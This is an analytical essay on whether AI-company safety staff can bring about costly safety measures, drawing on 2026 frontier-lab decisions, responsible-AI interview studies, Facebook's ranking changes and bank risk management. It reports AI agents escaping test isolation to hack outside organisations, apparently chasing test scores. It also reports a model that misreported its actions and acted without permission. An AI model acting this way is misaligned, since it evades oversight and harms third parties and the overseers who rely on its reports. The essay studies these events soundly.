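Some failures don't fit either explanation neatly. Most of the companies without bounties for flaws in their AI had signed the White House commitments more than 15 months before the study ended, and a modest programme would hardly have been a burden. Some may have thought the commitment made little sense for their business. But the companies were also unlikely to hear complaints if they did nothing, since the White House had set up no way to check.

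## Have costly safety measures been adopted, and did insiders bring them about?

The table of outcomes still has no clear case of a company adopting a costly measure, but several decisions from 2026 could qualify. OpenAI and Anthropic restricted one model, cancelled the release of another, paused some of their training and postponed the start of a major training run. Outsiders can roughly estimate what most of these decisions cost. It is much harder to find out whether safety staff brought them about, since leaders whose AI had just broken into other organisations' computers had plenty of reasons to be careful anyway.

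### A model too good at hacking

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, instead of offering it to all its customers, because it was concerned about the model's skill at hacking. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei discusses the cyber risk that the model revealed.

Anthropic lost whatever the excluded customers would have paid. Outsiders don't know how much that was, and the net loss may have been smaller. Large models use a lot of chips, so Anthropic could have used the spare ones to serve customers of its other models. A model too dangerous to sell widely is also good publicity. Still, the gross cost of keeping a company's best product from most of its customers is clearly not trivial.

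Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview three months before the AI break-ins of the summer became public, so it wasn't trying to repair its reputation after an accident. It is unclear whether safety staff persuaded Amodei to restrict the model or he wanted to anyway.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

In mid-July, Hugging Face detected an intrusion into its data processing systems. On July 21, OpenAI announced that its AI was responsible. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a test of their hacking skills, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn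 how the test was scored.

Other companies soon disclosed similar incidents. On July 30, Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta disclosed on August 5 that its Muse model had hacked another company during a test. On September 18, Google reported that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. KTVU notes that Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

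Before July, an insider who wanted better containment had to persuade managers that agents might escape from a test. These incidents made the danger much easier to understand, because agents had now escaped and managers had to explain why to the public.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused for two weeks some of the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and learns to repeat whatever scores well. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026).

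Two weeks is a noticeable delay for a company that releases models every month or two. The delay from the hold is harder to estimate because it depends on when the run would otherwise have started. OpenAI could presumably use some of the idle chips for other work. So the pauses delayed OpenAI, but probably left less compute unused than the size of the runs suggests.

The pauses didn't solve the problem. On September 20, an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The company then paused training of its most capable models. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI said on November 18 that its training halts were temporary and that it had strengthened the protection of its research systems. One addition, called Control Room, lets staff watch the computing jobs that models run inside the company and stop them quickly.

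### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was scrapping the release over safety concerns researchers had raised during internal testing. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was more deceptive and didn't always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes reached for outside tools even where that might be unsafe.

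This decision was separate from the training pause a week earlier. OpenAI told the Journal that the pause didn't affect GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI could limit its losses because it still had a new model to sell, GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. It also hoped to reuse the base model, the product of the long and expensive first stage of training, and do more reinforcement learning on it. But the company was cancelling a flagship release at an especially bad time. Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 5.5, which Mowshowitz thought gave Anthropic a clear lead among the most capable models.

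Mowshowitz's *AI #196* notes that OpenAI had released a successor, Astra 6.2, by November 26. If OpenAI would otherwise have launched GPT-6.1 Astra on October 1, its customers waited at most eight weeks for the next version. A delay of that length is moderate, but costly for a company that has just fallen behind.

Altman told CNBC that the decision was "normal course", because the model would not have been good for users. A critic could therefore argue, with some truth, that OpenAI had only declined to sell a bad product. Businesses don't want an agent with access to their computers to exceed its instructions or lie about what it did, and after July, OpenAI had good reason to fear the legal and political consequences if its agents did so again.

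But safety flaws often make a product worse too, and a company can still release it, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Altman's explanation shows that OpenAI benefited from cancelling the release, but not that cancelling cost it little.

### Anthropic's announcement of November 30

In his November essay, Amodei announced several changes that news reports sometimes treated as one. The main one was the six-week delay to pretraining. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted the time to improve its next models' alignment and protect their weights from theft. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers.

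Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers for detecting misuse weren't good enough yet. It had also limited its staff's use of one model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei calling these "costly delays". But the article treats the release pause and the training delay as one decision, which makes it sound as if both lasted six weeks.

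Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much the release pause cost. The company announced two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, so the pause either began after that or didn't cover them. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also reports that Anthropic had kept releasing models in recent months. The pause deserves little weight as evidence unless we know which launches were delayed and by how long.

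Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it won't use that model for research aimed at improving its successors. This gives researchers time to examine the model before it can influence the next one.

The transfer of staff may be the most expensive part in the long run. Dozens of people had already moved indefinitely to safety and security work, mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. The more than 100 who are now following them include several senior leaders, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Pretraining can restart in January, but the teams that build the models will be without these people for longer. The costs of the pretraining pause and the transfer overlap, since engineers with no training run to prepare for are easier to spare.

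### How much is six weeks?

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said they are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A six-week delay would use up about a quarter of a six-month lead or an eighth of a 12-month one.

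Another way to measure the delay is by how much the task horizon of the best models grows during it. A model's task horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. If the horizon of the best models doubles every four months, or about 122 days, it grows by a factor of 2^(*d*/122) in *d* days.

| Delay | Share of a doubling | Growth in the task horizon |
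|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.11 | 8% |
| Six weeks | 0.34 | 27% |
| 60 days | 0.49 | 41% |
| 90 days | 0.74 | 67% |

If the best models can handle 20-hour tasks when the delay begins, on this trend they could handle tasks of about 25 hours six weeks later. A company that made no progress during the delay would fall behind by that difference.

Anthropic is continuing its smaller research projects, which Amodei acknowledges will make up for some of the delay but by no means all of it, according to UA.News. A training run that starts in January can use what the company learns in December, so it should produce a somewhat better model than a run started in November. The net setback is therefore probably less than a third of a doubling, unless Anthropic extends the delay.

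Anthropic gives up much less in a 14-day wait than it would in a 14-day halt. It can keep selling the new model, if already released, and can use the previous one for research. It loses only the extra help the new model would have given its researchers during those two weeks. That loss would grow if each model were much better at research than the last.

Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a significantly more powerful model can help develop the next one. That is four to six times as long as the wait Anthropic is trying voluntarily. A longer wait would be easier to accept if every competitor had to observe it too. Anthropic is adopting the shorter wait alone and asking Congress to impose the longer one on everybody, as one would expect if adoption depends on cost.

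### A case in which staff changed the plan

A good test of insider influence is whether leaders have reversed a decision because staff warned them, with no public scandal to explain the change. The clearest example I know of is from February 2025, when Anthropic was about to launch Claude 3.7 Sonnet and members of its safety team warned Amodei that people might be able to use the model to create biological weapons.

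Amodei had strong reasons to release the model without delay. Competitors were hurrying to release their own, and he was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He still told the team to take the time it needed for rigorous tests. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less dangerous than it had feared, and Anthropic released it. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which retells a Bloomberg report, says that Amodei found the decision to delay painful.

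The staff clearly made a difference here. But the delay lasted less than a week, so it falls between an overnight test and the six-week delays that clearly count as expensive. The Responsible Scaling Policy of the time also helped the safety team, because Amodei would have had to break it to ignore a credible warning. Anthropic has since dropped the general promise to pause, which may leave its safety staff with less to appeal to.

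### Who brought about the decisions of 2026?

None of the 2026 decisions has as clear a history as the Claude 3.7 Sonnet case. The table compares them with that case on who pushed for each measure, whether it followed a public incident, and whether it lasted after news coverage faded.

| Measure | Who pushed for it | Timing | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Safety staff | No public incident | Less than a week |
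| Restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview | Unclear | Before the summer's break-ins became public | Unclear; Anthropic announced Mythos 5.2 in November |
| OpenAI's training pauses | Unclear | After Hugging Face, then after the September escape | Temporary |
| Cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers raised the concerns | After several incidents, but none involving this model | OpenAI released a successor within two months |
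| Anthropic's training delay | Amodei announced it; the role of staff is unclear | After the break-ins, but with no incident as its stated cause | At least until January |

OpenAI's training pauses seem to have been mainly reactions to its agents' escapes. Each pause came within a few weeks of an escape, and a company whose agents keep escaping has an obvious reason to stop and fix its containment. Safety staff may well have asked for a pause both times. But OpenAI would probably have paused anyway, because another break-in could have harmed it far more than losing two weeks.

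Insiders had more to do with the decision to cancel the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Somebody had to design tests for deception and unauthorised actions, run them on the new model and tell the leadership that it had got worse. Customers hadn't used the model yet, so their complaints couldn't have prompted the decision. Without the tests, OpenAI would have had little reason to cancel the launch. We don't know whether anyone argued for releasing it, so we can't tell whether the researchers won a dispute or everyone agreed once they had seen the results.

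Florida's attorney general asked a court for an emergency order to stop OpenAI developing ChatGPT until third parties had approved its guardrails. He posted a video about the motion the same day OpenAI's decision became public, so the motion is unlikely to have caused the decision. The wider threat of lawsuits and regulation may still have influenced OpenAI.

Anthropic's training delay is the hardest to explain. Amodei said it was not a response to a safety or security incident. But in September he had written that he had become convinced "over the last few months" that AI companies needed to be more prudent. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. This suggests he changed his mind partly because of what he saw inside his own company. Staff who measured that progress or warned him about it may have influenced him, and the break-ins may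 have too, even if none of them directly caused the delay.

Anthropic was also under pressure from people who had once supported it. Coxon had left the company in September over his fears about AI, and Nolan reports that several other prominent safety researchers had broken with it in recent months. On November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Coxon spoke to them. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

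The protest came too late to cause the delay, because Anthropic's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. The coalition's statement probably came too late as well. Coxon's resignation came early enough, but there is no evidence that it changed Amodei's plans. Likewise, the staff letter "Pacing the Frontier" can show leaders what their employees want, but it doesn't prove that the leaders would have acted differently without it.

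Still, Amodei thinks companies respond to what current and potential employees want. He tells people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to explain this to the companies they turned down, and he claims that once a few candidates do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has an interest in presenting his company as a good influence. But if he is right about other companies, a public resignation over safety should worry him too, since the people he most wants to hire will hear about it.

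### Did rivals make caution cheaper?

A delay puts a company at less of a disadvantage if its competitors are also slowing down. By the time Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, OpenAI had paused training twice and cancelled a release. On September 12, the chief executives of both companies had called for slower development, and OpenAI was planning to delay its stock market listing, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Mowshowitz also reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to set up a joint body for safety standards by early 2027.

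This fits Shlegeris's rushed reasonable developer, which spends more on safety when the race becomes less intense. Since OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic was ahead, Mowshowitz suggested in September that Anthropic release no new Opus or Mythos model until about the end of the year, unless a rival caught up or OpenAI released an upgrade. Anthropic, which had not promised to wait, announced Mythos 5.2 on November 9. OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by the end of that month, so any informal truce over releases was short.

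Constantin reports that, the day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in Gemini's abilities. Google and Anthropic had disclosed very similar incidents, in which their models hacked three organisations, yet by the end of November Anthropic was asking for a legal limit on self-improvement while Google was advertising its benefits. An outside shock therefore doesn't determine how a company responds. Its leaders' beliefs matter, and perhaps its staff's beliefs do too. The comparison is rough, since Google may have made changes that it didn't advertise.

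The companies also had political reasons to look cautious. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) asked what they stood to gain from warning the public about their own systems. Amodei presented Anthropic's measures as evidence that it believed in the legislation he was proposing. A chief executive who asks Congress to slow down a whole industry will be more persuasive if he has already slowed down his own company. That would make the six-week delay more valuable to Anthropic without shortening it.

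### OpenAI in 2024 and in 2026

OpenAI's behaviour in two periods is the closest thing to a controlled comparison. In 2023 and 2024, it routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests for more compute. In 2026, it paused training, put its largest run on hold, cancelled a flagship release and paid for expensive monitoring. Altman ran the company in both periods, except for a few days in November 2023, and competition was intense throughout.

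The break-in at Hugging Face explains the difference much better than insiders' political capital does. It showed that OpenAI's agents could cause real harm outside the company, and OpenAI accepted larger costs within weeks. If political capital were the reason, we would expect OpenAI's safety staff to have gained influence in the meantime, and there is little sign that they did. By 2026 both leaders of the Superalignment team had long since left, and OpenAI had recently fired three other safety researchers.

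However, the requests were different. The Superalignment team wanted compute for research on AI systems that didn't yet exist, which might have produced nothing useful for years. A training pause in August 2026 protected OpenAI against a repeat of something that had just happened. Leaders might have refused the first request and accepted the second in any year. Knowing whether OpenAI gave long-term safety research more compute after July would be more informative, but we can't infer that from the pauses.

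The GPT-4o update is a closer comparison with GPT-6.1 Astra. In both cases, people testing the model before its launch noticed something wrong with its behaviour. OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update anyway in April 2025, but cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026.

Better evidence probably explains much of the difference. In 2025, the testers had only a hunch to weigh against good test results. In 2026, the tests showed that the model had become more deceptive. A manager who trusted data over hunches might therefore have made both decisions.

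But OpenAI had also promised, after the GPT-4o episode in 2025, to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour. If that promise helped to stop GPT-6.1 Astra, the embarrassment over GPT-4o gave testers influence they could still use 17 months later. This is plausible but not established, because OpenAI hasn't said that the promise decided the case.

OpenAI may be about to do something similar with what it learned in 2026. After the September escape, it published guidelines for deciding whether a training run is safe enough to begin. They call for a written case that the risks are acceptable, a chance for staff to record their dissent, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. OpenAI describes a full safety case as an aspiration and says it is still working on a framework. Mowshowitz welcomed the list but wanted more people, including the board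 and technical staff, to be able to stop a run.

If OpenAI adopts and follows these rules, its head of safety will be able to hold up an expensive training run by withholding approval. That would be much more power than Leike had when he asked for chips. It would also be a better sign of lasting change than a two-week pause, because a formal veto remains after press coverage fades. But a chief executive could overrule the head of safety or appoint someone who always approves.

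### What survives of the strict version?

Taken literally, the claim that safety researchers lose whenever safety is expensive is wrong. OpenAI's own researchers raised safety concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company cancelled the flagship release while a competitor was ahead. A critic can reply that the model was a poor product or that OpenAI was afraid of another scandal. Both are probably true, but they explain why the company was willing to accept the loss. To defend the literal claim, the critic would have to show that the cancellation wasn't costly, and OpenAI's decision to cancel doesn't show that.

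Anthropic's training delay is a better example of a costly measure but a worse example of insider influence. Even though some research continues, the delay is a large sacrifice in a close race, and no accident forced its timing. But Amodei may have needed little persuading from his staff. The delay therefore shows that a frontier developer can accept an expensive safety measure, but not that insiders can get one from a reluctant leader.

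The claim that insiders nearly always lose when safety is expensive is easier to defend than the claim that they always do. The known exceptions are few and small, and most came after the industry's worst public accidents to that point. The longest clearly measured delay is six weeks, and OpenAI replaced its cancelled model within two months. As far as outsiders know, neither company has permanently given up a valuable model or capability for safety.

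The graded version also appears within a single measure, with companies adopting the easier parts first. Anthropic has let in outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, according to CyberScoop, but Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks evaluators at the AI companies aren't getting the full employee-like access they were offered. He believes the companies are acting in good faith but have intellectual property to protect, which makes full access expensive and annoying to provide.

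The events of 2026 mostly suggest that outside shocks led the companies to spend more on safety, and that insiders helped decide how. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's leaders would have accepted some expensive response regardless of who worked for them, but they could have chosen a showy one that did little good. Recommending better containment, monitoring and tests for deception took people who understood the problem, some of whom had probably wanted these measures for years. This is real influence, though it depends on events that no insider controls.

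It also means that insiders should prepare before they have the power to get what they want. A team that has already designed a monitoring system can offer it to frightened executives the week after an accident, instead of starting then and perhaps finishing after the fear has passed. The ten employees in Shlegeris's essay could do much of this preparation on a small budget, though colleagues would have to adopt their work when the time comes.

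Anthropic's delay will provide a harder test of insiders' influence in January. Amodei has promised to extend it if he isn't satisfied with the company's progress on safety and security. If his safety staff say they need longer, and he agrees while Google and OpenAI are releasing new models and no new accident is in the news, it will be much harder to attribute the extension to outside pressure.

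## What do studies of safety, ethics and risk staff in companies show?

The decisions of 2026 come from a handful of companies, and outsiders seldom know who argued for what. Researchers have studied similar arguments at many more companies, mostly by interviewing people who work on "responsible AI", which covers the fairness, privacy, transparency and safety of AI products. Few of these studies look at frontier developers or extreme risks. But responsible-AI workers, like safety researchers, have to persuade colleagues with deadlines to do extra work.

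*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), the broadest survey of this research, reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies published up to August 2025. More than 120 of them mention that companies give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Staff often have to fit their checks into timetables and budgets that product teams set, which may leave time for only superficial tests. The review also reports that people "frequently" meet pushback from leaders when the work would cost money or delay a launch, but it cites only six studies for this. That finding is close to the critics' claim, but weaker, because the critics say safety loses whenever it is expensive.

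This evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. Interviews can show what people remember and how they explain it, but they don't measure what share of requests a company refused. Five of the review's nine authors work for Microsoft, which sells AI products, though their conclusions are unflattering to the industry.

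Most of the studies also concern older kinds of machine learning. Deng and colleagues call for research on companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, where fast development and high stakes may change how decisions are made. Such research seems feasible. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) includes interviews with seven research scientists at frontier AI companies and four who had left such companies, though its main topic was the automation of AI research, not what happens to safety requests.

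### Launch dates, metrics and persuasion

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) gives one of the most detailed accounts of how these requests fail. The researchers contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Of these, 21 were mainly current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and the other four worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. The researchers also spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars.

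The ethics workers generally found their colleagues agreeable, but product teams that said they were happy to help often resisted when a recommendation would delay a launch. Product managers controlled the time and money, and leaders set launch dates with investors' expectations in mind. A former ethics worker said that sometimes "no VP is willing to advocate for our team getting in the way" of a launch. Some managers never asked for advice. One director said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised the company's algorithms for racial bias.

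How expensive a safety measure is also depends on how close the launch date is. Teams that consulted ethics workers early could change a product's direction fairly easily. Many teams consulted them only after training the model, when following the same advice meant rushing to make changes before the deadline. If insiders lose in such cases, expense is the immediate reason, but the company could have avoided much of it by asking earlier.

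Ethics workers were at a further disadvantage because they struggled to express the benefits of their work in metrics like revenue and monthly users, which companies used to judge product teams. One interviewee had interned at a company that depended on keeping users engaged. His team was looking for proof that the company would lose more money by letting harmful content spread than by slowing it down, but he didn't think he saw such proof while he was there. The company could measure a fall in engagement straight away, while the harm was uncertain and might come much later. Without very strong evidence of harm, the company continued to put engagement first.

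Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) found many of the same problems in an earlier study, *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. In late 2019, they interviewed 26 people, 21 of them in the United States, at 19 organisations. Eleven did their responsible-AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. Interviewees most commonly said that their employers judged them on work that generated revenue. Several thought people listened to their concerns because of their own seniority, and many relied on personal relationships to get anything done.

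Most of the organisations in Rakova and colleagues' study acted only under outside pressure, especially from bad press. Some staff used this in meetings by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. The pattern resembles OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in, although in the study the threat of a scandal alone sometimes helped.

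Staff without formal authority have to rely on persuasion. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees worked out who had the most influence on each team and made sure they were in the room when he presented his results. Another rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics", and told teams she was there to help them make a better product. This is a sensible way to promote a measure that improves the product, but it is much less useful for one that would keep a product off the market, which is the kind that matters most to the critics' claim.

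Influence that depends on relationships is also easy to lose. Ali and colleagues found that companies often reorganised their teams, which separated ethics workers from the colleagues they had won over. The intern had three bosses in three months. The Superalignment team's trouble after Sutskever stopped working with it may be an extreme case of the same problem.

Both sets of interviews could exaggerate how often ethics workers lose. The researchers found some participants through referrals from earlier ones, so many of them may know each other and share the same complaints. Many of the people who turned Ali and colleagues down cited non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, and their experiences might have been better or worse than those of the participants. But product managers, who are on the other side of these arguments, partly agree with the ethics workers. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*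 (2025) studied product managers who work with generative AI and found that a lack of incentives was one of the three main barriers they named to using it responsibly. Their companies gave them little reason to sacrifice speed. The other two barriers were uncertainty and unclear responsibility, which can block a measure even if it would take little time or money.

Direct observation also suggests that cheap measures can fail. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), researchers sat in on 11 meetings and four working sessions at one technology organisation in 2023. They had planned to improve its templates, checklists and audits for responsible AI, but found that the more pressing problem was staff who resisted using them. Templates and checklists cost a company little, though they take up employees' time. Another obstacle is that even people whose job is responsible AI often lack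 the expertise to do it well, as more than 120 of the studies in Deng and colleagues' review found.

The interviews therefore fit the graded version of the critics' claim better than the strict one. Workers describe cost as a common reason for losing, and they try to make their tools easier to use because they expect this to increase adoption. But they also lose for other reasons, and none of these studies reports how often companies adopt cheap requests compared with expensive ones.

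### A cost threshold at Facebook

Internal documents disclosed in 2021 contain reported comments by Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the trade-offs of one safety measure. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on the documents, gives the fullest account.

In 2018, Facebook changed its News Feed to favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Internally, it scored a like as one point, a reshare without text as five, and a significant comment as 30. The new algorithm also promoted posts that it predicted people would comment on or share as they passed along a chain of reshares, which Facebook called "downstream MSI". Facebook's data scientists found that heavily reshared posts contained far too much misinformation, violence and abuse.

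Facebook's "integrity team" was responsible for limiting such problems. Early tests showed that reducing downstream MSI for civic and health posts helped limit the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. Gizmodo's index of the leaked documents lists a launch note for the change. Hagey and Horwitz report that Facebook was already making changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar.

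In April 2020, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, presented Zuckerberg with several proposals, including extending the change to other posts. According to the memo she wrote afterwards, he was open to testing this but did not think Facebook could "go broad". "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact," she wrote.

Frances Haugen, a former employee and whistleblower, later told a Senate subcommittee that Zuckerberg had chosen not to remove downstream MSI that April, Good Morning America reported. That report matches Hagey and Horwitz's account of his main decision. But it lists Myanmar among the places where he could have removed downstream MSI, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that changes were already under way there.

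This is about as close as outsiders get to observing a cutoff directly. As Stepanov reported it, Zuckerberg's condition was that Facebook could launch the change if he considered the expected fall in MSI immaterial, but not otherwise. That is the strict version's cutoff, measured in MSI. In most other cases, outsiders have to infer the cutoff from what a company did, but here the chief executive apparently stated it before anyone knew the result of a broad test.

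It also helps that Facebook considered narrow and broad changes based on the same method within a few months. Differences in the quality of the idea or the skill of the staff therefore can't explain much of the outcome. However, the two changes may have differed in how much harm they prevented for each unit of engagement lost. Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Posts affected | Harm prevented | Engagement lost | Harm prevented per unit lost |
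|---|---|---|---|
| Civic and health | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| All others | 50 | 19 | 2.6 |

A leader who refuses to lose more than five units of engagement would accept the change for civic and health posts and reject it for the others. A leader with no fixed limit, who wants at least five units of harm prevented for each unit of engagement lost, would make the same choices. The two would disagree only if the broader change prevented much more harm. If it prevented 500 units, or about 26 for each unit of engagement lost, the second leader would accept it and the first would still refuse.

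Zuckerberg's reported condition mentions only MSI and not the harm prevented, so he sounds more like the first leader. But this was one sentence in a colleague's summary of a meeting, and he may have weighed the benefits without saying so. We also don't know how large a loss he would have considered "material", or how much the broader change would have reduced MSI.

Facebook had accepted some loss of engagement before. When Zuckerberg announced the 2018 overhaul, he warned that people would spend less time on the platform, and they did. But internal documents show that Facebook also wanted to reverse a decline in comments and other interactions, so it was partly trading one kind of engagement for another.

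Facebook's integrity team also had better evidence than the GPT-4o update's testers who had only a feeling that something was wrong. The team's test results favoured its proposal, at least for civic and health posts, but that wasn't enough to get it adopted more widely.

In August 2021, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. By then, critics had blamed the platform for its role in the protests that led to the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. A Facebook vice president said that, for sensitive topics like politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. Staff had proposed a similar measure about 16 months earlier, before the company was willing to accept the tradeoff.

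Such gains aren't necessarily permanent. In January 2025, Facebook's parent company, Meta, told the teams that rank posts to stop penalising misinformation, according to Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading*. That penalty was separate from the change to downstream MSI, but its removal shows that a company can withdraw safeguards its staff have built.

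### Do risk staff with formal authority do better?

Stepanov could propose the change but had no power to make it. Responsible-AI workers also complain that they lack power, and many would like formal authority over products. Ali and colleagues' interviewees wanted reviews early in development and the right to require changes before a launch. Rakova and colleagues discussed their preliminary findings with 13 small groups at a conference workshop. Several groups proposed that people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, should be able to veto an AI system without being overruled.

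Formal authority may not be enough. Deng and colleagues report that a few companies have set up boards to review their algorithms, but that these boards often lack clear authority, resources or a place in the normal development process. Banks are a useful place to look for whether real authority helps, because they have employed risk managers for much longer.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied the 74 largest publicly listed bank holding companies (companies that own one or more banks) in the United States. They collected information by hand on how each company organised its risk management and used it to calculate a risk management index. A high score means that the company's risk managers have a strong and independent formal position, which should make them better able to resist colleagues who want to take more risk. The index doesn't measure how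 often they succeed.

In the 2013 Journal of Finance version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli found that companies with a high index in 2006, just before the financial crisis, held fewer mortgage-backed securities issued by private firms. During the crisis, these companies had fewer bad loans, better share returns and lower tail risk, meaning less danger of rare but very large losses. Between 1995 and 2010, a higher index in one period was followed by lower tail risk and a higher return on assets.

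The problem is that bank leaders who dislike risk may appoint a powerful risk officer and also avoid dangerous investments, even if the officer never changes anybody's mind. The same problem arises with Anthropic's training delay, which Amodei may have wanted whatever his safety staff said.

In their working paper, Ellul and Yerramilli partly deal with this by comparing each company with itself over the years 2000 to 2008. In simplified form, their method is to estimate the equation

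risk(*i*, *t*) = *a*(*i*) + *b* × index(*i*, *t*) + controls + error

where *i* is the company and *t* is the year. The term *a*(*i*) stands for the company's usual level of risk, so a bank that has always been cautious no longer distorts the result. The controls include the company's size, its profitability and how closely the chief executive's pay depends on performance. The important number is *b*, which turned out to be negative. In other words, a company tended to take less risk when its risk management was stronger than usual for that company.

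This method can't fully separate risk managers' influence from a change in what their leaders want. A new chief executive might strengthen the risk department and sell risky investments in the same year, and the department's estimated effect would then include part of the chief executive's. Past losses could also lead a bank both to improve its controls and to take less risk. Ellul and Yerramilli report that their result holds after they allow for such feedback between risk and controls. Their conclusion that strong controls restrain risk-taking is therefore plausible, but the true effect could be smaller than they estimate.

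It is also unclear how costly the risk managers' advice was. Banks that held fewer mortgage-backed securities probably gave up some income during the boom, but banks with stronger risk management had higher returns over the longer period. *Risk governance*, a study of American banks after regulators intervened, similarly found that performance improved significantly at banks with board-level "risk appetite" practices, which concern how much risk a bank is willing to take. Formal authority may therefore help staff win measures that are expensive now but profitable later. The bank studies are less informative about measures that would never benefit a company financially.

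### What carries over to AI companies?

The most useful lesson from banking is probably that formal authority matters, and frontier developers have only partly applied it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 75% for clear rules about who decides whether to release a model, but 0% for having a management-level risk committee that meets regularly. The 0% may be a little harsh, since OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does some of the work of such a committee. Still, the rules give safety staff a reliable way to be heard but no power to stop a release, because the chief executive has the final say.

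Bank risk managers have more help from the law. Since the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act has required American bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on their boards (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*). This requirement protects the committee's existence even when leaders find it inconvenient. Responsible-AI workers also use regulation to win support for their work, and Deng and colleagues found that even expected laws can persuade companies to spend more on it. But AI safety researchers often ask for measures that no current or expected law requires, so they can't always use this argument.

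Banks can also measure their losses much more easily than AI companies can. Borrowers default often, so a risk manager can compare past forecasts with what happened and estimate what a bad decision would cost. Nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes. A safety researcher who wants to delay a model for months is more like the intern who couldn't prove that harmful content would cost his company money. The AI break-ins of 2026 provide some evidence about agents that escape from tests, but very little about how often a more capable model would cause a disaster.

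Frontier safety researchers should have more influence than the people in the interview studies, because qualified staff are scarce. Many of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees were volunteers, and Deng and colleagues describe some responsible-AI roles as fragile and insecure. But even for a researcher who is hard to replace, threatening to leave is a poor substitute for formal authority, because a researcher can resign only once, while a risk officer with a veto can block one product after another.

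The leaders of frontier developers, several of whom have publicly warned of a catastrophe, may also allow a larger safety budget than Zuckerberg's condition suggests he would have allowed. But competition pushes them to allow less. Deng and colleagues found that start-ups had more trouble supporting responsible AI than large technology companies did, because the start-ups were struggling to survive and had to move fast. Frontier developers have far more money than most start-ups, but they are under similar pressure to move fast.

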